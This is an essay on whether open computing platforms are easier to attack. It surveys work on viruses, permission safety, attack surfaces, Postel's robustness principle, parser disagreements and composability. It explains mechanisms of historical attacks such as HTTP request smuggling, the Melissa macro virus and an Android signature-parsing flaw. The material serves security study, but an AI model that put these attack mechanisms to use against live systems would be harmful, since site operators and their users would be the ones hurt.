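# Openness and fragility in computing platforms: what flexibility, interoperability and backward compatibility cost in security

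## What "open" and "fragile" mean for a computing platform

A computing platform is a system that other people's programs, devices or services run on or depend on. Windows, the iPhone, a games console and a web browser are all platforms. Their makers differ in how much they let outsiders do. Anyone may write a program for Windows and give it to anyone else, while a console maker approves each game before the machine will run it. An old argument in computer security is that permissive platforms are less secure because outsiders can use the same freedom to add something useful or something malicious.

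*"Security vs. Interoperability" Arguments* (Landis, Bietti and Park, 2025) reviews European Union competition cases in which regulators wanted large companies to let other firms' products work with their own. Security warnings made up a significant part of the companies' resistance. The paper cautions that such warnings can be a pretext for keeping competitors out, but that the engineering problems behind them can also be real. Telling a pretext from a real problem requires some care with the word "open", which people use to mean at least four different things.

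### The basic terms

Baldwin and Woodard (2008), in *The Architecture of Platforms*, describe a platform as the part of a larger system that stays stable while other parts, which they call complements, vary around it. A phone's operating system changes slowly, while thousands of apps come and go. An **interface** is the agreed point of contact between a platform and its complements. When a word processor prints a letter, it passes the page to the operating system through a print function, so its own code doesn't depend on how the printer works. Baldwin and Woodard argue that interfaces are even more stable than the platform's internals, so whoever controls the interfaces controls the platform. The operating system's maker can rewrite all the code behind the print function, but can't remove the function without breaking the thousands of programs that call it.

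A **vulnerability** is a flaw that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a guidance page from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, includes implicit rules as well as written ones, and lists design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, alongside plain programming errors. Take a web shop that shows a customer order number 1042 at an address ending in 1042, and never checks whose order it is. Nobody at the shop wrote down that customers may not read each other's orders, but everybody assumed it. An **exploit** is an attack that succeeds in using such a flaw: here, typing 1041. (Programmers also use the word for the piece of code or crafted input that does the job.)

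The **attack surface** is all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or call its functions. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the points where an attacker can try to extract data. A home printer's attack surface includes its USB socket, Wi-Fi connection, settings page and the code that interprets incoming documents. A point belongs to the attack surface whether or not an attack there would succeed. The University of Wisconsin's *Glossary* of security terms describes a direct attack as one in which input at the attack surface triggers a vulnerability. Harm requires both a flaw and a way for an attacker to reach it, so a flaw is harmless only while it stays out of reach.

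The extent of the damage depends on a program's **authority**, meaning what it is permitted to read, change or trigger, as opposed to what it can compute. The standard example comes from Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained*. A solitaire game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game to a file the player chooses. On the widely used systems of the early 2000s, it ran with all the authority of the person who started it, so it could search that person's email and sell what it found. Vachon's *The Security Jawbreaker* compares access to a computer with access to a house, and in that comparison the solitaire game has its own key, like a family member, whereas the householder would escort an appliance technician to the job.

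Miller and Shapiro also distinguish authority from permission. If Alice may open a file and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission to open it. Working out what a program can bring about therefore requires looking at both its own permissions and what the programs it talks to will do for it.

### Four properties that share one name

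In the first sense of "open", a platform has a **visible source or design**, so outsiders can read its source code or the plans of the device. **Flexibility** is how far users and outsiders can change what a platform does, especially by running their own code on it. **Interoperability** is the ability to work with products made by others. **Backward compatibility** is continued support for older programs, devices, file formats or versions of a protocol, which is the set of rules two machines use to exchange messages.

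Landis and colleagues borrow from economics a distinction between two forms of interoperability. It is horizontal when similar products work *with* each other, as when users of one messaging service can write to users of another. It is vertical when a product runs *on* a platform, as an app does on a phone. Vertical interoperability overlaps with flexibility, and no definition will fully separate the two. For security, it is more useful to distinguish executing a stranger's code, which is a matter of flexibility, from accepting a stranger's data, which any interoperating system has to do even if it never runs outside code.

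Backward compatibility also matters outside computing. When FM radio went stereo, broadcasters sent the sum of the left and right channels in one signal and the difference in another, so that existing mono sets could play the sum alone. Without old sets to support, engineers could have chosen a simpler scheme. With each new release, software makers also choose between supporting older products and simplifying the design.

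The four properties come apart in ordinary products. The entries below are rough, and describe the usual retail version of each.

| Platform | Source | Flexibility | Interoperability | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux PC | Published | Anyone's programs, and changes to the system itself | Wide | Strong in the core, uneven in the software around it |
| Windows PC | Hidden | Anyone's programs | Wide | Very strong |
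| iPhone | Mostly hidden | Apps that Apple has checked, with few exceptions | Shared standards such as Wi-Fi; some functions restricted | Moderate; Apple retires old app formats |
| Games console | Hidden | Games the maker has approved | Narrow | Varies by model |
| Web browser | Published, for the core of most major ones | Any website's code, with little authority | Very wide | Very strong |

Windows and Linux differ mainly in the source column. Zittrain (2006), in *The Generative Internet*, counts both as open because people unaffiliated with the maker may write programs for either one, and owners may install those programs without the maker's permission. Most of what follows uses "open" in this sense, so Windows counts as open even though it is not open source.

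Consoles are closed in source and flexibility, but their makers can still offer considerable backward compatibility. The PlayStation 2 played discs made for the first PlayStation. Early models of the PlayStation 3 contained PlayStation 2 chips so that they could run its games, and Sony left those chips out of later models to save money. Landis and colleagues see flexibility as a choice too. In their view, PCs run almost anything and consoles do not because their makers chose different trade-offs, not because the machines differ fundamentally in security.

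The browser runs whatever code each website sends, usually without asking the user. It therefore runs programs from far more strangers than any other platform in the table, but it gives each program very little authority. One device can also hold several platforms. An iPhone owner who cannot install an unapproved app can still open any website and run its code inside the browser.

Economists who study platforms make a similar distinction. In *Opening Platforms*, Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2008) divide the people around a platform into roles: users, those who make complements for it, those who provide it to users, and those who develop its technology. A company can open or close each role separately. They treat working with rival platforms and staying compatible with earlier generations as separate decisions. They also ask who controls how the technology develops. This matters a great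 deal to competition policy, but it is not one of the four properties here, because a platform can run anyone's code while one company decides its future.

"Open hardware" has two meanings. The older one is physical interoperability, where a machine has slots and ports that accept anyone's parts. West (2003), in *How open is open enough*, credits much of the computer industry's evolution to standardized platforms that let buyers swap software and peripheral hardware in and out. The newer meaning is visible design, where a chip's designers publish its plans. An ordinary desktop PC is open only in the older sense, since it accepts graphics cards and keyboards from many firms while the plans of its processor stay secret. A chip with fully published plans can be soldered inside a sealed box with no ports at all. Sometimes only a chip's specification is public. RISC-V, for example, is a public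 specification of the instructions a processor must execute, but a company may build a processor to that specification and keep its circuit design private.

### Fragile is different from unreliable

From here on, fragility means how easily and how widely a deliberate attack makes a system fail. Failure includes stopping, leaking data and obeying the wrong person. Unreliability is failure without an attacker. The terminology database of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, reproduces a similar distinction between intentional threats, which come from an intelligent entity, and accidental ones, such as human error, equipment malfunction or a flood.

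The web shop with the guessable addresses is reliable. It may run for years without a crash, since honest customers follow the links they receive and never try another number. It is also very fragile, because someone with a ten-line script can copy every order in an evening. Miller and Shapiro make the corresponding point about the solitaire game, where no part of the operating system malfunctions. Both systems work as specified, but the way they grant authority makes them fragile.

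A program that rarely fails by chance can still be easy to make fail deliberately. Suppose it fails on one input in a billion, and each machine running it handles a million random inputs a day. Each machine will fail about once in a thousand days, which most owners would consider excellent. Across a thousand such machines, about one will fail each day while the rest keep running. But an attacker who has found the bad input can send it to all thousand in the same afternoon, and they can all fail together because they share the flaw.

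The two overlap. One definition of vulnerability collected by NIST covers a weakness that someone may exploit on purpose or that an event may trigger by accident, and many bugs can be triggered either way. But a platform's crash rate is poor evidence of how well it will resist attack. A program that crashes every week is still hard to attack if it runs on a computer with no network connection and a single trusted user.

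### The argument

With these terms in place, the case against open platforms has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Flexibility.** What someone can change for the user, someone can also change against the user.
2. **Interoperability.** A system that works with strangers must accept input from parties it does not control.
3. **Backward compatibility.** Support for old programs, devices and protocols keeps old, weak parts within an attacker's reach.
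4. **No free design.** No design keeps these benefits without the added risk.

*Conclusion:* other things equal, a more open platform is easier to attack.

None of the four premises concerns whether a platform's source code is public. People disagree about whether published code helps defenders more than attackers, but the argument does not depend on the answer. Someone could accept all four premises and still believe that every platform should publish its source.

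Premises 1 to 3 each describe a route for an attacker. On their own, they leave open the obvious reply that a careful engineer can keep the feature and guard the route. Premise 4 rules out that reply, so the argument depends more on it than on the other three. It is also by far the boldest of the four, because it is a claim about every possible design.

The phrase "other things equal" also matters because a Windows PC and a console differ in flexibility, but also in how many people use them for banking, how quickly their makers repair flaws and how much an attacker could gain. If one suffers more attacks, any of these differences could be the reason. Better evidence comes from comparing a single platform before and after its maker opens or closes something, or two copies of the same product with a feature switched on in only one. A platform that is easier to attack is not necessarily worse,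 since people accept added risk for things they want. The conclusion does not settle how much risk is worth accepting.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for premise 1 would be attacks that use a platform's extension features exactly as its makers intended, with no bug involved, as when a solitaire game reads the player's email. Such attacks are easy to miss in the usual statistics. A count of repaired programming errors would not include the solitaire game, and whether the game exploits a vulnerability at all depends on whether the player's expectation that a card game will leave email alone counts as an implicit rule. The premise would look weaker if code added by outsiders could run freely without reaching anything the user cares about. It would also matter less in practice if attackers mostly got in through built-in parts, which both locked and flexible platforms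 have.

Few people would deny premise 2 as stated, but it is less clear whether interoperability adds much hostile input to what a system would receive anyway. A messaging service that admits only its own users still delivers messages from millions of people its operator has never met. Evidence that interoperability adds much more would be flaws in code that exists only to handle other makers' products, and attacks that stop when the owner turns that code off. If closed services suffered the same attacks at the same rate, premise 2 would still be true but would give little reason to think interoperability makes systems less secure.

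Premise 3 is that old parts remain reachable and that they are weak. Attacks that make two up-to-date machines use an outdated mode would support both claims. The claim that old parts are weak is more doubtful, because people have had longer to find and fix the flaws in old code. Premise 3 would need to be limited to particular kinds of old parts if researchers found fewer remaining vulnerabilities per line in old code than in new code, or if makers withdrew support for an old format and successful attacks did not fall.

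A single working counterexample would refute premise 4, while support for it can only build up gradually, as attempts at a secure open design end up giving back some of the openness. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) directly denies the premise. It argues that programmers habitually grant excess authority for the sake of functionality, and that users could have both functionality and security if programmers granted only the least authority each task needs. Landis and colleagues mention outside software on Linux as a sign that designers can build in interoperability and security together from the start, though they say they do not mean to praise the security of their examples.

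Whether opening a platform makes it less safe depends on the baseline. Suppose a phone maker admits outside apps and, in the same release, sharply limits what any app can reach. The new phone may well be safer than last year's closed one, but a phone with the new limits and no outside apps might be safer still. A critic of premise 4 will compare the new phone with last year's, a defender will compare it with the closed phone that has the same limits, and both can be right. The defender's comparison holds other things equal, but under it even a one-in-a-million increase in risk would support the premise. The added risk justifies closing a platform only if it is large enough to matter after the best available protections are in place.

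## Flexibility: running anyone's code and adding features

Premise 1 is that anything someone can change to help the user, someone can also change to harm the user. Zittrain defends it most fully. He admired open PCs and feared that their insecurity would push buyers towards locked devices.

### The argument from generativity

Zittrain wants to protect **generativity**, a technology's capacity to produce unplanned change through the work of a large, uncoordinated public. He divides it into four parts. Leverage is how much effort the technology saves, so a sharp knife has more of it than a blunt one. Adaptability is the range of uses people can put the technology to, with or without modifying it. Paper, for example, can be used for writing or wrapping fish, while a plough has little use off the field. Ease of mastery is how little skill people need to use the technology and rework it. Accessibility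 is how easily people can obtain and control it, and high prices, licensing rules and secrecy can all reduce it.

None of the four qualities depends on what a person intends to do. In 2006 a virus writer could buy the same cheap PC as everyone else, learn from the same manuals and target almost 900 million machines. Windows gave outside programmers enough access to change almost anything about how a PC behaved. That access was as useful for writing spyware as it was for writing a screen reader for blind people.

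Zittrain concludes that the danger is inherent in the PC, not just a result of bad programming. A PC's operating system has to let the owner run other people's code, because that is what makes the machine a PC, and this means the owner can also run hostile code. Better engineering would remove particular flaws in Windows but not this risk. He thinks the same is true of the Mac and Unix.

He contrasts the PC with two networks whose operators could separate data from instructions. In the early 1970s, callers discovered that a 2,600-hertz tone signalled to AT&T's long-distance network that a line was idle, and that a toy whistle from a cereal box made that tone. They could dial a toll-free number, blow the whistle, and then call a number that normally cost money without being charged. AT&T responded by moving the control signals out of the channel that carried voices. CompuServe, an online service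 of the 1980s, treated its customers' computers as simple terminals that exchanged data with the central machines and never ran programs from them, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could not have spread among its customers. On the Internet, the same connection delivers both news pages and new programs. Separating the two would stop ordinary users from writing a program and giving it to millions of strangers.

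Some of Zittrain's examples fit his claim better than others. The Morris worm of 1988, which affected between 1,000 and 6,000 computers, got in by guessing passwords and using a known flaw. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected 90% of one kind of Microsoft server within fifteen minutes. It used a programming error and didn't need any user's agreement. It ran entirely in the server's memory without installing a program, so it would also have infected a locked machine with the same faulty service. SoBig.F, later that year, is a better example. It arrived as an email attachment that people opened, and it soon accounted for over 70% of the world's email.

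Fixing bugs does little to stop attacks like SoBig.F, because the computer's owner chooses to run the program. Windows XP warned users when it could not verify a program's publisher and asked whether they were sure they wanted to run it. Zittrain doubts that many could answer sensibly, because at that moment they know only that they want the program to work.

Grimmelmann and Ohm (2010), in *Dr. Generative*, review the book that Zittrain later wrote on the same theme. They accept generativity as an idea but deny that any machine has ever had it without limits. Their main example is the Apple II, which Zittrain treats as a model of an open computer. They argue that it succeeded partly because it was not fully generative. Earlier hobbyists had to solder their computers together from kits. Apple soldered the circuits in place, which gave buyers less freedom over the hardware but let far more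 people start writing software.

Grimmelmann and Ohm find the same trade-off in programming languages. A C program can write to almost any part of a computer's memory, which gives its author fine control but also makes it easy to overwrite the wrong part, an error that viruses often exploit. Java's designers withheld that control. Grimmelmann and Ohm also complain that Zittrain lists generative and non-generative products without offering a way to measure the difference. Premise 1 has the same problem, because "more flexible" has no single meaning if a designer can remove freedom in one place and add it in another, and the amount of risk depends on which freedom changed.

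Zittrain's book also proposes moving some protection out of the PC and putting more of it in the network. He thought this would breach the Internet's end-to-end principle, which leaves most functions to the machines at the edges. Van Schewick, in *Do we need a new generativity principle?*, replies that the principle never ruled this out. If only the network can identify and stop a flood of traffic from thousands of hijacked machines, the principle allows the network to do it. PCs can then stay as programmable as before.

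### How far an infection can spread

Zittrain focuses mainly on what happens when an owner runs a hostile program. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, asked how far such a program could then spread, and gave a proof. He defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. The definition does not require harm, so a utility that spreads from program to program, compressing each one with the user's permission, counts as a virus. So does a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, when someone uses it to build its own next version.

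Cohen's result needs three conditions:

1. **Sharing.** Information can pass from one user to another.
2. **Transitivity.** A user can pass on what came from someone else, knowingly or not.
3. **General interpretation.** A recipient's computer can treat information as a program. An interpreter for the language BASIC, for instance, takes text that somebody typed and carries it out.

If all three hold, a virus can reach everyone connected to its starting point by a chain of sharing. Suppose Ben runs programs written by Ana, Cleo runs Ben's, Dan runs Cleo's and Eva runs Dan's. Ana's calendar program carries a virus. When Ben starts it, the virus runs with his permissions, so it can modify the programs he has written. When Cleo runs one of the modified programs, the virus infects hers. It spreads the same way to Dan's programs and then to Eva's, though Eva may never have heard of Ana. The table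 shows what happens if Dan stops running Cleo's programs.

| Infection starts with | Can reach, with all four links | Can reach, without the link from Cleo to Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cleo, Dan, Eva | Ben, Cleo |
| Ben | Cleo, Dan, Eva | Cleo |
| Cleo | Dan, Eva | Nobody |
| Dan | Eva | Eva |
| Eva | Nobody | Nobody |

With four links there are ten routes from one person to another, and removing the link between Cleo and Dan leaves four routes. This works so well only because no other link bypasses the one removed. If Eva also ran Ben's programs, a virus from Ana would still reach her, and only Dan would be safe. Dan also loses the use of Cleo's programs.

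Cohen looked for less drastic limits, such as a cap on the number of times anything may change hands. With a cap of one, Ben could use Ana's program, but nothing it had influenced could go on to Cleo. Cleo could then share with Ben without worrying about whom he trusts. But tracing influence exactly is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays practical as the system grows. Approximate methods err on the side of caution and label more and more files as off limits, so users become increasingly isolated. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy at the time.

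Cohen (1984), in *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, also tried this on working machines and deliberately used no programming flaws, so his trials are close to ideal evidence for premise 1. In November 1983 he put a virus into *vd*, a new program that showed graphically how files were arranged on a Unix computer, and announced *vd* on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials the virus gained full rights on the system within an hour. The average was under 30 minutes and the fastest was under five. Even people who knew about the attack were infected. Administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them, using accounts with full rights. Cohen carried out each infection by hand for safety, so the times are only a rough guide to how fast a virus would spread by itself.

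A second demonstration used a computer with military-style access rules, the Bell-LaPadula model, which stop secrets from moving down to people with lower clearance. The rules let information move up, and a virus is information, so Cohen's virus spread from a lower level to a higher one without breaking any rule. A designer can add the opposite rule and forbid people to read anything from a less trusted source. But if both rules use the same boundaries, no information can cross between levels, and the users are isolated again.

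Cohen then measured who shared with whom on two systems and found that a few users accounted for most of the sharing. On one machine, a virus would have spread to 160 users on average from a system account, compared with 24 from an ordinary user's account. He estimated that some simple changes in procedure, such as giving administrators a separate account for everyday work, would slow an attack by several orders of magnitude without reducing what people could do. The chain of sharing determines how far a virus can spread, but its speed depends heavily on habits that have little to do with flexibility.

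Detection software cannot be a complete remedy, because Cohen showed that no program can always tell whether another program is a virus. Suppose someone has built a detector that is always right. A programmer can then write a program that runs the detector on its own code. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, it does nothing, so it is not a virus. Otherwise, it infects another file, so it is one. The detector is wrong in both cases. A detector can still be written to catch any particular virus, but some other virus will get past it.

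### Predicting where permissions end up

Detection concerns what a program will do. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked a related question about permissions. A system's permissions can be pictured as a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where each cell lists what that user may do with that file. The system has rules for changing the table, such as "whoever owns a file may let someone else read it". The safety question is whether any sequence of permitted changes could put a particular right in a cell where it does not belong.

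Harrison and colleagues proved that an algorithm can answer this question in restricted cases, but that no algorithm can answer it for every system their model allows. The proof uses the table as a computer, with cells standing for places in memory, rights for symbols, and each rule carrying out one step of a calculation. The last rule leaks a right only if the calculation finishes. A general method for predicting leaks would therefore also predict whether any calculation will finish, and Turing had shown in 1936 that no general method can do that.

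Restricting the rules makes the question answerable again. One way is to let each rule make only a single change to the table. Another is to forbid creating new users and files, because then the table can take only a finite number of forms and a computer can, in principle, check them all.

The best-known restricted system is the take-grant model, which represents users and files as points joined by arrows. Under its four rules, someone with a "take" right over another party may copy that party's rights, someone with a "grant" right may pass on their own rights, and users may create new objects and give up rights they hold. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A Linear Time Algorithm for Deciding Subject Security*, showed how to answer the safety question in time proportional to the size of the diagram. If every point is a user willing to cooperate, the method only has to look for a chain of take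 and grant arrows, pointing either way, between the person who wants a right and someone who has it. A Purdue University doctoral thesis, *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, extended the model and used it to find security weaknesses in an existing computer system and work out fixes.

A system can be shown to be safe even though safety is undecidable in general. If no rule in a system ever grants the right to delete files, that right can never leak, and anyone can see this by reading the rules. Harrison and colleagues proved that no single procedure can decide safety for every system, but a designer only needs to understand one system. Cohen's result covers where a virus can spread, but not how likely it is to get there or how much damage it would do. Neither proof compares open platforms with closed ones. The maker of a locked console could write permission rules that are just as hard to analyse,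 and its programmers also run each other's code.

### What each added feature costs

A platform also becomes more flexible when its maker adds functions for outside programs to use. Each one enlarges the attack surface. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, proposed a way to measure by how much. They count the functions that exchange data with the outside, the channels, such as network connections, and the stored data that outsiders can influence. Each item gets a score:

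score = damage potential ÷ effort

A function's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and the attacker's effort depends on the access needed to call it. Adding up the scores gives separate totals for functions, channels and data.

A router's settings page can serve as an example, with invented values. Running as administrator counts as 5, and running as an ordinary user as 3. Access without a password counts as 1, and access with a password as 3. A page that runs as administrator and needs no password scores 5 ÷ 1 = 5. Requiring a password lowers the score to 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. If the page also runs as an ordinary user instead of as administrator, it scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The owner still has a settings page in all three versions.

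Manadhata and Wing warn that a large attack surface does not imply many vulnerabilities, because the measure does not account for how well the code is written. They used it to compare programs that do the same job, such as two mail servers, which differ in fewer other ways than a PC and a console do.

Counting items one at a time also leaves out the ways they combine. A set of *n* features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten features make 45. If users can switch each feature on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings. An eleventh feature adds ten pairs and doubles the number of settings. The formula gives the number of pairs a careful tester might have to consider, but few will contain a flaw, because most pairs, such as a clock and a font menu, never affect each other.

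The Melissa virus of 1999 exploited the interaction between two features that were useful in offices. Microsoft Word could run macros, which are small programs inside a document, and Microsoft's mail program Outlook let other programs send messages for the user. Melissa was a macro that made Outlook send the infected document to the first fifty entries in the victim's address book. Neither feature malfunctioned. Melissa is also a good example of general interpretation, since most people who opened the file thought of it as a document and didn't know they were running a program.

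Snyder, Taylor and Kanich (2017), in *Most Websites Don't Need to Vibrate*, tried to measure the benefits and security risks of browser features. (This is a different Snyder from the one who worked on take-grant.) They studied 74 standards, each a group of related functions that browsers offer to websites, such as those for playing sound, drawing 3D graphics or making a phone vibrate. To estimate a standard's benefit, they disabled it and had testers visit sites that used it to see whether anything noticeable stopped working. To estimate its security risk, they counted its known vulnerabilities, the lines of code behind it and the attacks on it that researchers had published.

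Blocking 15 of the 74 standards avoided 52.0% of the code paths connected with past vulnerabilities, and 94.7% of the measured sites worked as before. It also cut the number of possible pairs of standards by more than a third, from 2,701 to 1,711. Features are therefore linked to risk, but very unevenly, and a browser maker could have removed about half of the measured risk with little loss.

That "little loss" still affected about one site in nineteen, and a person who needs one of those sites may turn the blocking off. The estimate of risk is also indirect, because it relies on vulnerabilities that people had already found, and researchers may look harder at some features than at others. Browsers have changed a great deal since 2017, so the percentages are best treated as historical.

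Qian, Koo, Oh and colleagues (2020) took the same idea further in *Slimium*, removing unneeded features from the code of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Across 40 popular websites, they could remove an average of 53.1% of the feature code they had mapped, and with it 94 known vulnerabilities, or 61.4% of those they were tracking. The figures are higher partly because they fitted the browser to particular sites, which means that a browser trimmed for a bank's website may be no use for a video call.

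### Authority rather than computing power

The main objection to premise 1 is that the danger comes from a program's authority, meaning what it is allowed to read, write and send. Cohen's virus had to write to other people's program files, and Melissa had to send mail. A program that can perform any calculation but cannot read, write or send anything of value poses little threat. *Computer Viruses: Prevention, Detection, and Treatment* states that viruses depend on exploiting the legitimate capabilities of authorised users, and can do worse damage when the user is an administrator. On this view, a platform can let anyone's code run as long as it carefully restricts what that code can access.

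In Cohen's experiment, for example, the program *vd* only needed to read file names and draw on a screen, but like the solitaire game it ran with all the rights of whoever started it. If *vd* had been able to do only what its job required, the same virus inside it could not have spread, and its users would have lost nothing. The choice between C and Java is similar in a small way, since Java restricts direct access to memory but a Java program can still do any calculation that a C program can. In Manadhata and Wing's measure, too, lowering a function's privilege lowers its score without removing the function.

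I find this objection largely convincing, but it does not make the premise false.

Some programs are useful only because they have a lot of authority. A backup program must be able to read every file its owner cares about, and a photo editor must be able to overwrite photos. A compiler writes programs that other people will run, so a hostile compiler can pass a virus along Cohen's chain using only the authority it needs to compile.

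A program with little authority can also use a flaw in the platform to get more. The browser studies are relevant because a website's code starts with almost no authority but can still use dozens of standards, any of which may contain a mistake. Careful limits on authority therefore narrow premise 1 but don't remove it. A photo editor that can open only the pictures its user selects can still ruin those pictures, but it can't read the user's email unless it also gets past the limits.

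## Interoperability: accepting input from systems one does not control

A photo viewer has to open photos from strangers, even if it never runs their programs. If the viewer's own code mishandles a malformed photo, whoever made the photo may be able to take over the viewer. Premise 2 concerns this kind of risk, but it is an open question how much of the risk comes from working with other makers' products.

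### Being liberal in what one accepts

In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the Internet's early specifications, warned that people might interpret the specification of the Internet Protocol differently. He wrote that a program should therefore be "conservative in its sending behavior, and liberal in its receiving behavior". Under this rule, a mail program that receives a message with the parts of the date in the wrong order should work out which date the sender meant and show the message anyway. The rule helped programs by different authors work together while the specifications were still imperfect.

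Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue against applying the rule so broadly. Their *Maintaining Robust Protocols* is RFC 9413, part of the series in which Internet engineers publish standards and advice. They agree that software should recover from other programs' bugs and withstand hostile input, but they object to tolerating input for which the specification has no clear rule.

In the mail example, if most programs accept the wrong date order, the author of the faulty program never learns of the mistake. A new mail program that rejects such dates looks broken to its users, so it has to accept them too. Eventually the mistake becomes part of the protocol, though no specification mentions it. Programmers call this "bug-for-bug compatibility".

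Thomson and Schinazi describe a case from TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A browser opens a TLS connection with a message that can list optional extensions in any order. Some widely used servers closed the connection if the last extension was empty. Browser makers had to discover the bug and arrange their messages to avoid it.

Some argue that a protocol tends to settle into one of two stable states. In one, most programs are strict about the input they accept, so a faulty new program fails at once and its author fixes it. In the other, most programs are lenient, and new ones have to tolerate all the same errors.

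Most of this argument is about compatibility, and the TLS bug caused dropped connections rather than stolen data. But Thomson and Schinazi add that tolerance hides bugs, and that the danger is greatest where security depends on both sides understanding a message the same way. If they are right, a strict protocol can be safer and easier to interoperate with in the long run. That weakens premise 4, because at least some of the risk comes from leniency that isn't needed for interoperability.

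Strictness can also cause problems. Networks use the BGP protocol to tell each other which routes are available, and a network may pass on an error that someone else made. The BGP standard required equipment to reset the connection after any invalid update. Many operators' equipment responded more mildly, for example by treating the affected route as withdrawn. In 2015 a new standard adopted this practice and set exact rules for each kind of error, so that every maker could tolerate the same errors in the same way.

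Thomson and Schinazi accept that their advice does not suit devices that nobody can update, and that shutting out faulty programs can split a network. The Internet Architecture Board published the document with broad but not unanimous approval, because some engineers doubted that its advice applied in every situation.

### When two programs read one message differently

In HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to request web pages, a disagreement between servers can become an attack. A large website often has a front server that receives and checks visitors' requests and a back server that answers them. To save time, the front server sends many visitors' requests one after another over a single connection, so the back server has to work out where each request ends.

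HTTP/1.1 has two ways to show where a request ends. The request can state its total length, or it can arrive in chunks, each with its own length, followed by an empty chunk that marks the end. An attacker can send a request that uses both. If the front server goes by the total length and the server behind it goes by the chunks, they may disagree about where the request ends.

Suppose an attacker sends a request whose body the front server reads as 100 bytes long and the back server reads as 60. The back server treats the other 40 bytes as the beginning of a new request. When another visitor's request arrives, the back server joins it to those 40 bytes. The attacker has sent the back server a request that the front server never checked, and may have changed what the other visitor receives.

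Linhart, Klein, Heled and Orrin described this attack, request smuggling, in 2005. Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks* (2019) showed that it still worked on major websites. Kettle used it to replace a script on PayPal's sign-in page, which could have let him collect passwords. PayPal fixed the problem after he reported it.

Either server might have been safe on its own. Under the HTTP standard, chunks take precedence, and a server ought to treat a request with both kinds of length as an error. But if the line announcing the chunks is slightly malformed, a lenient server may accept it while a stricter one ignores it, so they again interpret the request differently. HTTP/2, a newer version, removes this ambiguity by giving each piece of a message an explicit length, but only if both servers use it. Many front servers translate requests back into the older version.

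*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, is a founding paper of language-theoretic security, a field that treats every input format as a language. The program that reads the format, called a **parser**, decides whether an input is valid and what its parts are. Whether anyone can check that two parsers accept the same inputs depends on how complicated the language is.

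| Kind of format | Example | Can one method always tell whether two parsers accept the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular: the parser needs only a fixed amount of memory | A date written as eight digits | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free: parts can nest inside each other, and the parser never has to guess | Correctly paired brackets | Yes, as a proof in 1997 established |
| General context-free: parts can nest, and the parser may have to guess | Strings that read the same backwards, where the parser cannot tell when it has reached the middle | No |

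The proof that the answer is no resembles Harrison and colleagues' proof about permissions. For any calculation, one can write a context-free grammar that accepts every text except a correct and complete record of that calculation. If the calculation never finishes, no such record exists, so the grammar accepts every text. A method for deciding whether any two grammars accept the same texts could therefore be used to decide whether any calculation finishes, by comparing its grammar with one that accepts everything. Turing had already proved that no method can decide this for every calculation.

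As with permissions, engineers may still be able to compare two particular parsers. They need to check that the parsers interpret each input the same way, as well as that they accept the same inputs. In request smuggling, both servers accept the attacker's bytes but divide them into different requests.

One remedy is to write a precise grammar and have a tool generate the parser from it. Some researchers had argued that context-free grammars cannot describe common features of network protocols precisely or concisely. Ganty, Köpf and Valero (2016) re-examined that claim in *A Language-theoretic View on Network Protocols* and built a working checker for HTTP messages from context-free grammars and simpler patterns.

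Two parsers within one company's product can also read the same file differently. Android checks an app's digital signature before installing it, to make sure nobody has altered the app. One program, written in Java, unpacked the app to check it, and another, written in C++, unpacked it again to install it. In 2013, researchers found that the two programs could read the same 16-bit length differently, for example as −3 in the Java program and 65,533 in the C++ one. An attacker could therefore arrange a file so that Android verified one set of contents and installed another.

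Android's developers first patched the two parsers separately, and later made both steps use the same one. Sharing a parser is a much better repair, but it is rarely possible when different companies own the two parsers. Interoperability can therefore make disagreements between parsers harder to fix, although it did not create the problem.

### Secure parts that leak when connected

Two systems can also leak information when each interprets the other's messages correctly. *Noninterference and the Composability of Security Properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines systems that handle both secret and public information, under the requirement that someone who sees only the public output should be unable to work out anything about the secret input. It shows that two systems can each meet this requirement separately but fail to meet it once connected.

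A simplified version of his example has two machines, A and B. Each receives secret messages and sends a random number of its own. At an agreed moment, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. With A alone, an observer learns nothing from the announcement about how many messages A received, because the random number A sent could have made the total odd or even.

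Now an engineer connects the two machines so that each receives everything the other sends. Only A receives secret messages from outside. Suppose the machines exchange seven messages and one secret message arrives. A has counted eight and announces "even", while B has counted seven and announces "odd". Without the secret message, both would have announced "odd". Anyone who hears different answers knows that at least one secret message came in.

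A's random messages had hidden the secret, but B counts those messages and so reveals it. Testing either machine alone would not expose the leak.

Nobody would build these machines for practical use, and McCullough did not claim that every connection leaks. He also defined a stricter requirement, called restrictiveness or hook-up security, that two connected systems meet if each meets it alone. Certifying two products separately does not automatically certify them when connected. A company that connects its own products faces the same problem, but it can inspect both. A company that connects to a rival's product may have only the rival's description of it.

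### Devices that can read memory

Physical interoperability creates a particularly direct risk. Many devices, such as network cards and fast disks, use direct memory access, which lets them read and write a computer's main memory without the processor copying every byte. Designers once had good reason to trust such devices because most sat inside the case. Thunderbolt extended direct memory access to an external socket, which many laptops also use for chargers and projectors.

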